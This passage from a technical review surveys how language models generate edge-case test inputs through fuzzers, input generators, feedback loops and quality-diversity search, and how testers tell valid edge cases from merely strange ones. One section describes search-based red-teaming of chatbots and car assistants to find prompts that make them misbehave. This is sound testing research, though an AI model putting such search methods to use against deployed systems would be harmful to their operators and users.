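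Results may also vary a lot between runs. The tool looks for references to other sections only in sentences it has already extracted, so following those references should not change how many it extracts. Yet it extracted 165 rules for HTTP without following references and 239 when it followed them, while for QUIC the number fell from 168 to 136. The paper gives one set of figures for each version of the tool, so small differences between versions may mean little. For QUIC, for example, the tool found 20 anomalies without following references and 16 when it followed them. The researchers suggest that the extra text distracted the model, but chance could explain the difference just as well.

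None of these figures shows how many distinct bugs each version would have found, which is what a tester most needs to know.

### Inputs that do not fit in a model's reply

Developers often require a model to reply in JSON so that other software can read the answer. CornerCase's prompts, for example, allow only a JSON list of tests. Bray's *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (2017), the standard for JSON, restricts strings to Unicode text and does not allow infinite numbers. Several useful test inputs are therefore awkward or impossible to write directly in JSON, though a line of Python can easily produce them.

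| Test input | Difficulty in JSON | Python |
|---|---|---|
| A single byte with the value 255 | It is not valid text | `b"\xff"` |
| NaN, the result of undefined arithmetic | JSON has no such number | `float("nan")` |
| The largest signed 64-bit integer | Some programs round it | `2**63 - 1` |
| A name of a million letters | The model has to write them all | `"a" * 1_000_000` |
| A JSON message with no closing bracket | It only fits inside a string | `'{"party": 2'` |

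Rounding can turn a test of the largest valid value into a test of the smallest invalid one without any warning to the tester. The largest signed 64-bit integer is 9,223,372,036,854,775,807. Many programs store JSON numbers in a form that is exact only up to about 9 quadrillion, so they round this integer up to 9,223,372,036,854,775,808, which is one past the limit.

Most of these problems have workarounds. For instance, a model can write a byte as the text "ff", as long as the test script is written to convert it.

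The test format can rule out invalid inputs that JSON would allow. If it defines the party size as an integer, no test can contain "tw0", however the tester words the request. CornerCase's SMTP format holds each command as free text, so a test can leave out an angle bracket. Its BGP format consists mostly of integers and yes-or-no settings, which leaves little room for malformed messages. All the BGP bugs the researchers found concerned how routers handled well-formed routes and sessions. The format is probably part of the reason, so the result does not show that the routers handle malformed messages well.

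Exact lengths are another difficulty. SMTP limits a command line to 512 bytes, including the two that end the line. A model writes tokens, not single letters, so it can easily miscount a long string. A program does not have this problem. The following Python code uses NOOP, an SMTP command that does nothing and can carry any text:

```python
for length in (511, 512, 513):
    command = b"NOOP " + b"a" * (length - 7) + b"\r\n"
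    send(command)
```

CornerCase has the model write out strings just below, at and just above a limit, but the paper does not report whether the strings had the intended lengths. If the limit is 512 bytes, a string that was meant to have 513 bytes but has 509 would be valid but labeled invalid. A tester could avoid this by extracting the rules as CornerCase does, then having the model write a short program to generate the strings for each rule about size.

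### Programs that generate inputs

Many developers of testing tools have moved to such programs, known as input generators. *SoK* (2026) reviews the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and repair security flaws automatically. Six of the teams used language models to create starting inputs for fuzzers, and all six had the model write Python scripts that produce the inputs rather than write the inputs directly.

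In *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) have language models write programs that generate test inputs, partly because much software does not read text. In FuzzBench, a widely used collection for comparing fuzzers, 73% of the programs accept only non-text inputs such as images, audio or other binary files. General-purpose language models can rarely write these files directly, but they can write Python code that uses an existing library to create them.

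The second reason is speed. If a model took 10 seconds to produce each image, a million images would take about 115 days. G²Fuzz has a model write generators, then passes the files they produce to AFL++, a standard fuzzer that makes small changes to them very quickly. It calls the model again only when the fuzzer stops reaching new code. A day of testing with GPT-3.5 cost less than $0.20 in model use. The tool found 10 new bugs in current software.

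Generators do not solve the problem of variety by themselves. When the researchers asked for 100 image generators that were as different as possible, many of the resulting images were repeats. Changing the temperature and similar settings did not help enough. The model's tendency to give a few typical answers now affects which programs it writes, and running a generator that makes only ordinary images more often will not produce unusual ones. G²Fuzz therefore also has the model modify its existing generators.

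A single generator can produce many kinds of test if it accepts settings. For programming competition problems, *CodeContests+* (2025) has a model write generators that take the size and other features of the input as arguments. The same command always produces the same test, so a developer can reproduce a failure, and changing the random seed gives more tests of the same kind. *CodeContests-O* (2026) requires the model to create corner cases by writing commands that run the generator, rather than writing the inputs itself. The model may also repair the generator if it lacks a useful option.

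### Generators that keep inputs valid

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs*, found that when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote inputs directly from the rules of competition problems, 40.10% of them were unintentionally invalid. The model made few mistakes on simple inputs, such as two integers, but more on demanding ones, such as a square table of numbers in which every row increases. Current models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

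TrickCatcher looks for bugs in programs that already pass their existing tests. It has a language model write an input generator that follows the rules and corrected versions of the program. It then uses the generated inputs for differential testing of all the versions.

One of their examples is a program that should check whether three numbers from 1 to 10 are 5, 5 and 7 in any order. The faulty version checks only whether they add up to 17, so it wrongly accepts 5, 4 and 8. Of the 1,000 possible inputs, 72 expose the bug, so a generator that picks 100 at random will find it more than 99.9% of the time. If the program failed only on 10, 10 and 10, the same generator would find the bug less than 10% of the time. Random generation works well for faults that affect many inputs, but the generator has to choose extreme values on purpose to find faults at a limit.

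Using a generator instead of having the model write inputs directly mainly reduced false alarms. In a test on 251 faulty C++ programs, the share of reported failures that were real bugs rose from 47% to 70%. The share of inputs that exposed a bug, ignoring false alarms, rose only from 25% to 29%. On correct programs, invalid inputs caused about 26 false alarms per program for an earlier method that had the model write 100 inputs directly, and none for TrickCatcher.

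Invalid inputs are useless for competition problems, which guarantee that the input follows the rules and don't define what should happen otherwise. But the guesthouse's form has to handle whatever guests type. TrickCatcher's prompt requires valid inputs, so its generators could not reveal missing validation, the most common type of bug that CornerCase found. The 40% of inputs that were invalid by accident would not be a good substitute, because a tester would not know which rule each one broke or whether it was near a limit.

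### Breaking the rules on purpose

*CodeHacker* (2026) uses a model to deliberately write both kinds of input to test a validator, a program that checks whether the tests for a competition problem follow the rules. The model writes clearly invalid inputs, such as a number above the maximum or a line in the wrong format, and valid inputs that look suspicious, such as zeros or the largest permitted values. A validator that accepts an invalid input is too loose, and one that rejects a valid input is too strict. The guesthouse's form is also a validator, so the same two kinds of input would work for testing it.

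Testlang, a language for describing input formats, makes it possible to break rules systematically. It is part of ATLANTIS, the system that won the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in 2025. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, describe how a model works out the rules from a program's source code, so the method doesn't need a written specification. The model records the fields of the input, their types and sizes, and how they depend on each other. For a program that stores bookings in binary files, part of the description might look like this:

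```json
{
  "name": "Booking",
  "kind": "struct",
  "fields": [
    {"name": "name_length", "kind": "int", "byte_size": 2},
    {"name": "guest_name", "kind": "string",
     "len": {"kind": "field", "name": "name_length"}}
  ]
}
```

The last line means that the first field gives the length of the second. Other software can then generate valid bookings from the description or break it in chosen ways:

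- It can set a number to an extreme value, here 0 or 65,535.
- It can break a single rule, to test how the program handles errors.
- It can change how two fields relate, for example by giving the name "Ada" a stated length of 500.

The third change produces a contradictory input like the one that triggers Heartbleed. CornerCase would miss it unless a specification stated that the two lengths must match, whereas Testlang records the relationship between them as part of the format.

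This also avoids the limits of JSON, because the model's reply is valid JSON but the inputs built from it can contain any bytes. For formats that are too complex to describe this way, the model can attach a Python generator, which the system runs to check for errors before using it. For well-known formats such as XML, the model can use an existing generator and focus on the unusual parts of the input.

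Kim and colleagues claim significant advantages over traditional fuzzing, but the competition results are more modest. ATLANTIS produced 118 inputs that the organisers confirmed as triggering a vulnerability. Testlang produced 8 of them (6.8%), while the ordinary fuzzers supplied with the challenges produced 58 (49.2%). These figures may understate Testlang's contribution, because they count only the component that produced the final input. The components shared their inputs, so a fuzzer may have found some of its 58 by altering one from Testlang. Comparing runs with and without Testlang would measure its contribution better.

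## How can past bugs and test results steer a model towards unusual inputs?

Showing a model programs that triggered earlier bugs helps more than just asking it for strange tests. Test results can also guide the model by showing which code its tests never ran and which planted faults they missed. But examples from past bugs tend to lead the model to faults like those already found, and an unusual value doesn't raise code coverage if it runs the same code as an ordinary value already tested.

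### Priming a model with past bugs

*Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of showing a language model past bugs, in a tool called FuzzGPT. FuzzGPT tests PyTorch and TensorFlow, two libraries for building neural networks, by running short Python programs that each call a library function. Random generation rarely produces such programs, because they must be valid Python and their array sizes must be compatible.

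An earlier tool, TitanFuzz, had shown that language models can write valid programs of this kind. Codex, an OpenAI model for code, wrote 25 programs for each library function, and a second model altered them. But the programs resembled everyday code, which the libraries' many users had in effect already tried. With the alterations, the tests ran 23,823 lines of PyTorch's code, up only slightly from 22,584.

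To get less ordinary programs, Deng and colleagues collected code from bug reports and fixes, 1,750 snippets for PyTorch and 633 for TensorFlow. They used the snippets in three ways:

- **Few-shot examples:** the prompt contains six past bugs, each with the name of the faulty function, the title of the bug report and the code. It ends with the name of a new function. The model first describes a possible bug in that function, then writes a program to trigger it.
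- **Partial programs:** the prompt contains the first part of one past program and a comment that the code reveals a bug in a new function. The model writes the rest.
- **Fine-tuning:** the researchers trained CodeGen, an open model, on all the snippets for one library.

A tester at the guesthouse could use the first method by giving a model six bookings that once broke the form and asking for a booking that might break the invoice page.

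The table shows how many lines of each library the tests ran and what share of the generated programs were valid. FuzzGPT wrote 100 programs per function.

| Method | PyTorch lines | Valid | TensorFlow lines | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TitanFuzz | 23,823 | – | 107,685 | – |
| Few-shot examples | 35,426 | 27% | 146,487 | 17% |
| Partial programs | 38,284 | 6% | 126,193 | 2% |
| Fine-tuning | 36,463 | 28% | 125,832 | 12% |

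Partial programs covered the most PyTorch code even though 94% of them were invalid. The reused code may already reach unusual parts of the library, and a program that fails can still run error-handling code. The method worked less well on TensorFlow, perhaps because it had fewer past programs to reuse.

FuzzGPT covered 60.70% more code than TitanFuzz on PyTorch and 36.03% more on TensorFlow. Each figure comes from a different FuzzGPT method, the one that did best on that library. FuzzGPT also had Codex write four times as many programs per function as TitanFuzz did. But when both tools used only 25 programs from Codex, without altering them, FuzzGPT's few-shot method still covered 43% more PyTorch code and 26% more TensorFlow code, so most of the advantage does not depend on the number of programs.

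The few-shot method found 76 bugs. Developers confirmed 61 of them, including 49 that were new, and 11 of the new ones were security vulnerabilities or had high priority. TitanFuzz could find only 11 of the 49 with the same oracles. Rerunning the past programs found only 2, so the model did much more than repeat its examples.

One of the new bugs involved copying an array into TensorFlow and then changing the original. The copy should stay the same, but on a CPU it changed too. Few programmers would write this sequence in normal work. Before writing the test program, the model had described the problem as a "buffer sharing issue", which seems to be the correct cause. Google's security team confirmed the bug as a vulnerability.

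### Asking for strange programs without past bugs

Deng and colleagues also tried giving ChatGPT instructions but no past bugs. They asked it for programs that used 50 PyTorch functions, either in a typical way or in one of several unusual ways.

| Requested use | Library functions used | Valid programs | Lines run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 102 | 55% | 20,454 |
| Unlike the training data | 190 | 48% | 21,077 |
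| Unconventional | 212 | 42% | 20,759 |
| Very strange | 181 | 36% | 20,377 |

Asking for unusual programs roughly doubled the number of library functions that the valid programs used, but barely changed the number of lines they ran. Valid programs from the "very strange" request ran slightly fewer lines than those from the request for typical programs.

The line counts probably understate the difference. TitanFuzz's tests for all 1,593 PyTorch functions covered only 23,823 lines, so most of the 20,454 lines must be code that almost any program runs. A 3% gain in the total could be a much larger gain in the code that depends on the test.

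Even so, past bugs helped more. On the same 50 functions, Codex covered 22,917 lines when the prompt only stated that the code should reveal a bug, and 25,893 when the prompt also included the first part of a past program. Because the model was the same, this is better evidence for the value of past bugs than a comparison with ChatGPT.

Codex and CodeGen are several generations old. Newer fuzzers such as G²Fuzz often have a model write input generators instead, and G²Fuzz uses its test results to decide when to call the model again.

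### Feeding test results back to the model

Other tools return the results to the model after every round. A typical loop has five steps:

1. The model writes some tests.
2. Software runs them and records which branches of the program they reached.
3. A tool plants small faults in copies of the program and checks which ones the tests catch.
4. The next prompt lists the branches that no test reached and the faults that no test caught.
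5. The model writes more tests, and the loop continues until the results stop improving or the budget runs out.

Suppose the guesthouse gives a discount for stays of more than 28 nights, and the first test is a stay of 3 nights. The coverage report shows that the discount code never ran, so the model adds a stay of 40 nights. Both branches have now run, and the report shows no more gaps. But if a tool changes "more than 28" to "28 or more", both tests still pass. If the model is told that this fault survived, it can work out that only a stay of exactly 28 nights would expose it.

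Planted faults can lead a model to a boundary value that coverage would miss, which is consistent with the gains Shi and colleagues found from mutation feedback.

### A search that remembers earlier rounds

Lalan, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search*, built a more elaborate loop for Python code. "Stateful" means that the system keeps a record of earlier tests and their results. It divides the work among five components:

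- The actor proposes edge cases. In the first round it uses fixed rules, such as boundary values and very large inputs, and after that a language model takes over.
- The executor runs the edge cases in an isolated environment.
- The adversary plants faults in the code.
- The critic calculates a score.
- The controller stores the record, passes it to the actor and decides when to stop.

Before rescaling, the score is

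R = [αc + β(κ + max(0, 0.5(κ − θ)))] · γμ.

Here *c* measures the exceptions that the edge cases caused, κ is their code coverage and μ is the share of planted faults they caught. Coverage above the threshold θ adds a bonus, and α, β and γ are adjustable weights.

Because the formula multiplies everything by μ, tests that run a lot of code but catch few faults score badly. Suppose all the weights are 1, θ is 0.5 and there are no exceptions. Tests with 90% coverage that catch 10% of the faults score (0.9 + 0.2) × 0.1 = 0.11. Tests with 60% coverage that catch half the faults score (0.6 + 0.05) × 0.5 = 0.325, about three times as much.

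The reward for exceptions is less well targeted, because an exception is often the correct response to a bad input. If the guesthouse's form rejects a party of 9 by raising an exception, the published formula gives the same kind of credit as for a crash.

Lalan and colleagues report substantial gains over simpler prompts, but their results are mixed. On HumanEval, the search with Llama 70B covered 90.0% of lines, while a prompt with one example covered 90.9%. About 62% of the problems needed no model calls during the search, because the fixed rules in the first round were enough. This leaves little room to measure the benefit of a better search.

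The researchers also tested the system on 48 larger files from real projects. The table shows the percentage coverage of the finished tests.

| Method | Lines | Branches |
|---|---|---|
| Search with Llama 70B | 29.8 | 16.6 |
| Search with o4-mini | 28.2 | 15.3 |
| Search with Gemma 2 27B | 27.0 | 14.9 |
| Prompt with three examples | 25.4 | 17.4 |

The search covered more lines with all three models, but the prompt with three examples covered more branches. Lalan and colleagues suggest that their search favours inputs that cause exceptions, which may test one path thoroughly and neglect the alternative. That would make sense, because the search rewards exceptions. It also took at least three rounds for most files, so a fairer comparison would repeat the simple prompt until it had used as much computation as the search.

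After each round, the system keeps only the edge cases with the highest scores. The paper claims that this preserves diversity, but the ranking doesn't account for how similar the cases are. The prompt tells the model not to repeat earlier cases, but if the model repeats them anyway, ten near copies of one good test could fill the list.

### Keeping the best input in each cell

Quality-diversity search avoids this problem by making inputs compete only with others of the same kind. One well-known version, MAP-Elites (2015), works as follows:

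1. Choose some features of the inputs or the program's responses, and divide their possible values into a grid.
2. Choose a score that measures how good an input is.
3. Generate some inputs and keep the one with the highest score in each cell.
4. Pick a stored input, change it slightly and find the cell in which the new version belongs.
5. Store the new version if the cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant, then return to step 4.

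Suppose the guesthouse's tester uses party size and length of stay as features, and scores each booking by how many planted faults it catches. After a few rounds, the grid might look like this, with scores in brackets.

| | Under 1 person | 1 to 8 people | Over 8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 night | Empty | 2 people, 0 nights (3) | Empty |
| 1 to 13 nights | 0 people, 3 nights (2) | 8 people, 1 night (5) | 9 people, 2 nights (4) |
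| 14 nights or more | Empty | 4 people, 14 nights (1) | Empty |

Three new bookings then arrive. A booking for 9 people and 1 night scores 5, so it replaces the one for 9 people and 2 nights. A booking for 8 people and 13 nights scores 4, but the search discards it because its cell already holds a booking that scored 5. A booking for 0 people and 0 nights scores only 1, but the search keeps it because its cell is empty.

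The grid now holds six bookings. A search that kept only the five highest-scoring of the eight bookings would have dropped every booking for fewer than 1 person and every stay of 14 nights or more.

A language model can supply the new inputs in steps 3 and 4, though the grid also works without one. The search behind Persona Policies used a similar grid.

### Searching for software boundaries

Akbarova, Dobslaw and colleagues (2026), in *SETBVE*, apply quality-diversity search to boundary values. Their tool, also called SETBVE, needs no specification or source code and uses no language model. Each cell of its grid holds a pair of inputs, and the score is the program derivative, which measures how sharply the output changes between them:

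PD = distance between outputs / distance between inputs.

Suppose the form shows "Booked" for a party of 8 and "Too many guests" for a party of 9, and these messages are 0.9 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The inputs differ by 1, so the pair scores 0.9 / 1 = 0.9. Parties of 2 and 12 produce the same two messages but differ by 10, so they score only 0.9 / 10 = 0.09. A search for high scores therefore moves towards the exact limit on party size.

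The grid's features include input length and the number of errors a pair causes (none, one or two). One component of SETBVE draws random pairs, a second alters stored pairs to fill more cells, and a third searches for more pairs near the best ones.

In tests on 30 functions that take whole numbers, SETBVE covered up to 90 percentage points more of the grid than AutoBVA, an earlier tool that looks only for the sharpest changes. AutoBVA typically stopped improving after 30 seconds, while SETBVE was still improving in ten-minute runs. For a function that sorts people into weight categories by height and weight, AutoBVA found only a few points on the line between "normal" and "overweight", while SETBVE traced it across a wide range of heights.

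The wider search finds lower-quality pairs on average. On a function that checks dates, the simplest version of SETBVE filled about 80% of the grid cells that any method had filled, while AutoBVA filled about 5%. But SETBVE's pairs averaged 0.24 for sharpness, relative to the best pair known for each cell, and AutoBVA's averaged 0.96. AutoBVA was not designed to fill that grid, so the coverage comparison favours SETBVE.

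That simplest version only draws random pairs and keeps the best one per cell, so most of its success came from the grid and from how it drew the numbers. When the researchers drew 64-bit integers with equal probability, the search found no sharp boundaries in the date function. Nearly all such numbers are enormous, so they can't be a real day or month. The successful version drew small numbers much more often.

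SETBVE's way of altering inputs works for numbers, but it's less clear what a small change to an email address would be. *Automated Exploration and Explanation of Software Boundaries* (Akbarova, 2026) describes ABEX, a successor to SETBVE that uses language models to solve this problem. One model monitors the grid for gaps. Others write a strategy in ordinary language for filling a gap, and another follows it to produce new pairs.

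ABEX found meaningful boundaries in functions that take text, lists or mixed types, without any type-specific code. Strategies for writing new pairs mostly filled empty cells, while those for altering stored pairs mostly sharpened the boundaries. A poor strategy does little harm, because running the program shows that the strategy has found nothing new. Each run uses millions of tokens and costs a few dollars.

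Neither tool's evaluation shows whether a fuller grid leads to more bugs, because Akbarova left fault detection out of scope. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) used quality-diversity search to collect varied programs written by language models, then counted the edge cases they exercised on 50 functions. The collections covered 34% more edge cases, including empty inputs, large inputs and negative numbers, than those from an earlier quality-diversity method. This comes a little closer to answering the question, but the count doesn't include faults either.

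### Widening the tests of language models

The same search can widen the range of prompts used to test language models. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, traces this use mainly to *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), which applies quality-diversity search to red-teaming (deliberately looking for inputs that make a system misbehave). It places prompts in a grid of features so that the search covers many kinds of weakness instead of repeatedly finding the same one.

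A related approach rewards novelty directly, without a grid. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, used it to test the safety of chatbots and the reliability of assistants for navigation and car controls. Their method has four main steps:

1. Software chooses a combination of features, such as a topic, a tone and a disturbance like filler words or a misheard word.
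2. A language model writes a request with those features.
3. The system answers, and a judging model scores the answer. For the car assistants, software also checks the result against the request.
4. An evolutionary algorithm combines and alters the features of the most promising requests, and the cycle repeats.

The search aims for bad answers and also for requests that differ from those that have already caused failures. If *A* is the archive of past failures, the novelty of a request *x* is its distance from the most similar one:

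D(x) = min over t in A of d(t, x).

Suppose the guesthouse's booking agent has failed on "Room for too, please", where speech recognition misheard "two". A near copy might have a novelty of 0.1, and a request to check out before checking in might have 0.8. In the car-control tests, a failure entered the archive only if its novelty was above 0.2. The method also regularly replaces requests that caused no failure. The version below draws several candidates and inserts the one furthest from the archive.

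The table gives the average number of failures found for four of the 18 system-model pairs. "Combinations" is a method that systematically combines features.

| System and model | Search without novelty | Search with novelty | Combinations | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety, GPT-4o | 216 | 114 | 79 | 77 |
| Navigation, GPT-5 | 209 | 116 | 49 | 56 |
| Car controls, GPT-5 | 133 | 76 | 66 | 40 |
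| Car controls, GPT-4o | 82 | 43 | 61 | 19 |

Rewarding novelty roughly halved the number of failures found in these four cases, but increased the number of failure types found on all five systems tested. This can be worthwhile, because a hundred requests in which a navigation assistant ignores the minimum restaurant rating may reveal only one fault, which developers need to learn about only once.

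In four of the six car-control cases, combinatorial testing found more failures than either version with a novelty reward. The abstract's claim that every guided version found substantially more failures than random or combinatorial testing in nearly all cases is therefore too strong for these two versions. Car controls have a fairly small set of settings, such as open or closed windows, which may suit a systematic method like combinatorial testing.

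The distance also compares the wording and meaning of requests, not the faults behind them. A search that rewards distance should still find more kinds of fault on average, but a very different request can fail for a reason already seen, and a new fault can turn up in a request similar to an earlier one.

### Choosing the features of the grid

A grid spreads tests only across the features that someone has chosen. Yadav tested this with a customer-service agent for an airline. A language model extracted 30 requirements from the airline's policy and wrote an ordinary scenario, an edge case and a difficult but harmless scenario for each, filling a grid of 90 cells. Yadav then introduced seven defects, one at a time, and counted a defect as detected if the agent's pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

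Tests with 30 ordinary scenarios detected none of the seven defects. Tests with 30 scenarios of mixed kinds, selected at random 20 times for each defect, detected the defect in 6 of 140 attempts. Five of those six detections were of the same defect, which made the agent transfer every customer to a human.

Part of the problem was averaging over the whole grid. One defect removed the agent's ability to cancel reservations, which 12 of the 90 scenarios required. The agent had passed 8 of these 12 before the change and none afterwards, so its pass rate on them fell by 67 points. Across all 90 scenarios, the pass rate fell by 8 points, which was too little to count as a detection. If a defect affects only *b* of the scenarios that the agent used to pass, it can lower the pass rate over *N* scenarios by at most *b*/*N*, which here was 8/90, or about 9 points. Adding more scenarios about other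 subjects would have made the failure even harder to see.

Other defects had no suitable cell in the grid. Deleting the rule about cancelling within 24 hours affected none of the requirements recorded there, so none of the 90 scenarios targeted that defect. In a second test with a retail agent, the grid had no requirement about transfers to a human. Yadav proposes adding features of the agent's behaviour to the grid, such as whether it transfers the customer or which tools it uses, but has not tested this.

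The study is a small pilot. The same model played both the agent and the customer and judged many of the conversations, and each scenario ran only once per version of the agent, so some results may not recur. But the limit of *b*/*N* is simple arithmetic and applies to any test suite that reports only an average.

### What past bugs and coverage leave out

Past bugs can only guide a model towards faults that resemble ones already reported. A new product has no bug history, and mistakes that nobody notices are never recorded. One of the FuzzGPT bugs that Deng and colleagues highlight is a crash in a PyTorch function for rearranging images when the input is an empty array. They credit an example in the prompt for the discovery, and the bug report they cite for that example describes a crash in the same function on the same kind of input. The new bug may therefore be closely related to the old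 one.

More examples don't necessarily help either. FuzzGPT's coverage rose sharply with the first few examples in the prompt and then declined, perhaps because too many examples restricted what the model wrote. Choosing examples from functions similar to the one under test worked no better than choosing them at random. This suggests that a lesson from one part of a program, such as trying an empty input, can carry over to another. A guesthouse testing a new booking form could therefore start by giving the model examples of bugs from its old form, or from other people's.

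Coverage has a different weakness. The earlier function `confirm` never checks for parties below 1, so a call with a party of −1 runs the same lines as a call with a party of 7, and coverage gives no reason to keep the first call. But if the form later gains a separate page for bank transfers, an ordinary booking paid by transfer will run new code and earn full credit.

Planted faults only partly solve this problem. A tool can change "more than 8" to "8 or more", which leads the model to test a party of exactly 8. But these tools usually alter existing code, and the bug in `confirm` is a missing check. A party of 7 would catch most other changes to the function just as well as a party of −1 would.

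A grid with a separate column for parties below 1 would keep the −1 as soon as it appeared, even though that input ran no new code and caught no additional planted fault. But the tester has to think of that column first. Where written rules exist, a model could extract them one at a time, as in CornerCase. Each rule could then become a feature of the grid, with one cell for inputs that obey it and another for inputs that break it.

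## How can a useful edge case be told from a merely strange one?

An unusual input makes a useful test if the system is required to handle it and the tester can work out the correct response. A crash may not be a bug if the system was never required to handle the input, and a test with the wrong expected response can flag a bug that doesn't exist or miss a real one. Language models make both kinds of mistake, and many testing tools add to the problem by discarding every test that fails.

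### One invalid input in two settings

One web server can hold many sites, so a request specifies the site in a line called the Host header. When Singha and colleagues sent the web server Caddy a request with an empty Host header, Caddy returned files instead of an error, a bug the developers fixed. Anyone can send anything to a public server, so it must reject invalid requests.

Suppose the same server has a function that finds a site's folder from the site's name. The function's contract, which states what callers must supply and what they get in return, requires a name of at least one character. If a tester calls the function directly with an empty name and it crashes, the crash is a false alarm because the test broke the contract.

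The contract makes the calling code responsible for checking the name. If that code lets an empty name through, a real request can cause the same crash, and the bug is in the calling code. A tester who finds a crash inside a program should therefore try to reproduce it using only the inputs that real users control.

### Checking validity with an online judge

Many contracts are incomplete or were never written down, so testers need other ways to decide which inputs are valid. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSpecBench*, used the online judge of a programming site, which runs programs on submitted inputs and rejects inputs that break a problem's rules. They built tests for 2,494 problems in four steps:

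1. Three language models write inputs for each problem, some valid and some deliberately invalid.
2. Software removes duplicates and submits the rest to the judge.
3. If the judge accepts an input, such as (10, 4), its output (here 2.5) becomes the expected result. If the judge rejects an input, such as ("a", "b"), the input becomes a test of preconditions, which are the conditions that an input must meet.
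4. The process repeats until there are 50 valid and 50 invalid inputs, if the problem allows that many.

The judge determines whether an input is valid and what the right response is without human review, but only because someone has already written the checks and a correct solution. The prompt for step 1 also excluded very large inputs, so the tests omit one important kind of edge case.

The researchers then had 15 models write code that checks inputs and outputs, using only each problem's description. A model passed a problem if its code accepted every valid case and rejected every invalid one. The best model, GPT-5-mini, passed 47.0% of problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all the valid cases for 88.1% of problems but rejected all the invalid ones for only 52.8%, so its checks were more often too permissive than too strict.

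This standard is strict because a single mistake among more than 200 cases fails the problem. Counted case by case, Gemini accepted 94.8% of valid cases and rejected 94.3% of invalid ones. These rates are more relevant to a tester who wants a model to sort inputs. In two models the researchers examined, about half of the errors involved the wrong type or range. One check wrongly rejected 134,217,727 because it set an upper limit of 100 million.

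On 500 issues from real software projects, the checks were more often too strict than too permissive. Overly strict checks make a tester discard valid edge cases, while overly permissive ones cause false alarms. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, passing 20.2%, but a third of its failures came from missing imports or undefined names, so they are weak evidence of how well it judges validity.

### When an invalid input looks like a caught bug

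Invalid inputs can also make a test generator look better than it is. Researchers often run a generated input on one program that a judge has accepted as correct and treat that program's output as the right answer. If the input is invalid, that output is arbitrary. A faulty program may return something else, and the difference then counts as a caught bug.

In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two small Qwen models write test inputs for 114 programming problems, then used software to add altered versions of those inputs. With the altered inputs, the share of faulty programs caught seemed to rise by 11.6 and 12.6 percentage points for the two models. When the researchers removed every test on which two additional accepted programs failed or disagreed, the gains fell to 2.1 and 2.2 points.

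Two doctoral students then judged 300 of the disputed inputs from this and an earlier set of problems, without knowing how the programs had behaved. When the sample is weighted to represent all the disputed inputs, both students considered 94.4% invalid and 3.6% valid. Requiring several programs to agree is therefore a good filter, but it discards some valid inputs that are hard enough to make accepted programs disagree, and a tester would particularly want to keep those.

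The loss also depends on where the inputs come from. Both students considered 28% of the disputed inputs valid in sets written entirely by a model, compared with 2% in sets that included altered versions. The first figure comes from only 50 inputs, but it suggests that the loss from filtering is greater for inputs that a model wrote on purpose.

### Working out the right response

When a model writes a wrong test, the mistake is usually in the expected result, not the input. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) examined wrong tests by GPT-4.1 nano on seven benchmarks. On six of them, the expected result was the problem in 80% to 91% of cases. The two models in the study by Liang and colleagues gave the right output only 28% and 50% of the time, even for inputs on which all the accepted programs agreed. All these models are small, so stronger ones should do better.

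The expected result should come from what the program is meant to do, because a model that copies it from the existing code will copy any bugs too. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, which they describe as a pilot study, Ma and Eisty (2026) gave five models written requirements for ten real bugs. The models' expected results agreed more with the requirements than with the program under test.

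Nexus also starts from the description. Four instances of a model with different roles, including an edge-case specialist, criticise the proposed results. The model then writes its own version of the program, runs the tests on it and revises the tests that fail. On one benchmark, this raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy to 57.7%, compared with 46.3% for the best earlier method. However, if the model misreads the description, its program and its expected results may contain the same mistake and so match.

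Testers can avoid some of this difficulty by checking a general property instead of an exact result. For a party of −1, they can check that the form does not confirm the booking, even if they don't know how the error message should be worded.

### Tools that keep only passing tests

*How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that about half of LLM-generated tests fail, probably mostly because their expected results are wrong. Many tools therefore keep only the tests that pass on the current code. But if the code has a bug, a correct test of the affected behaviour will fail, and these tools will discard it.

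In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) tested three test generators on 287 faulty student programs. GitHub Copilot writes tests without running them. CoverAgent discards tests that fail or add no code coverage, and CoverUp has a model try to repair failing tests. The researchers ran each test suite on the faulty program and on a correct one. A suite reveals the bug if it fails only on the faulty program, and endorses the bug if it fails only on the correct one.

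| Tool | Reveals the bug | Fails on both | Passes on both | Endorses the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 194 | 66 | 15 | 12 |
| CoverAgent | 470 (discarded) | 1,296 (discarded) | 116 | 171 |
| CoverUp | 400 (discarded) | 235 (discarded) | 29 | 62 |

Of the suites the tools kept, 60% of CoverAgent's and 68% of CoverUp's asserted buggy behavior as correct, compared with 4% of Copilot's. These shares are high partly because every program in the study was faulty. CoverUp also produced no suite for 196 of the 287 programs, so its suites asserted buggy behavior as correct for 22% of all the programs. The filters removed many bad tests, since 73% of the suites CoverAgent discarded also failed on the correct program. But a failure on the faulty program doesn't by itself show whether the test or the program is wrong.

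The researchers also tried a bug from SymPy, a mathematics library that had the wrong Morse code for the digit 1 for more than three years. Both filtering tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1, which could have revealed the error.

### Have later tools changed?

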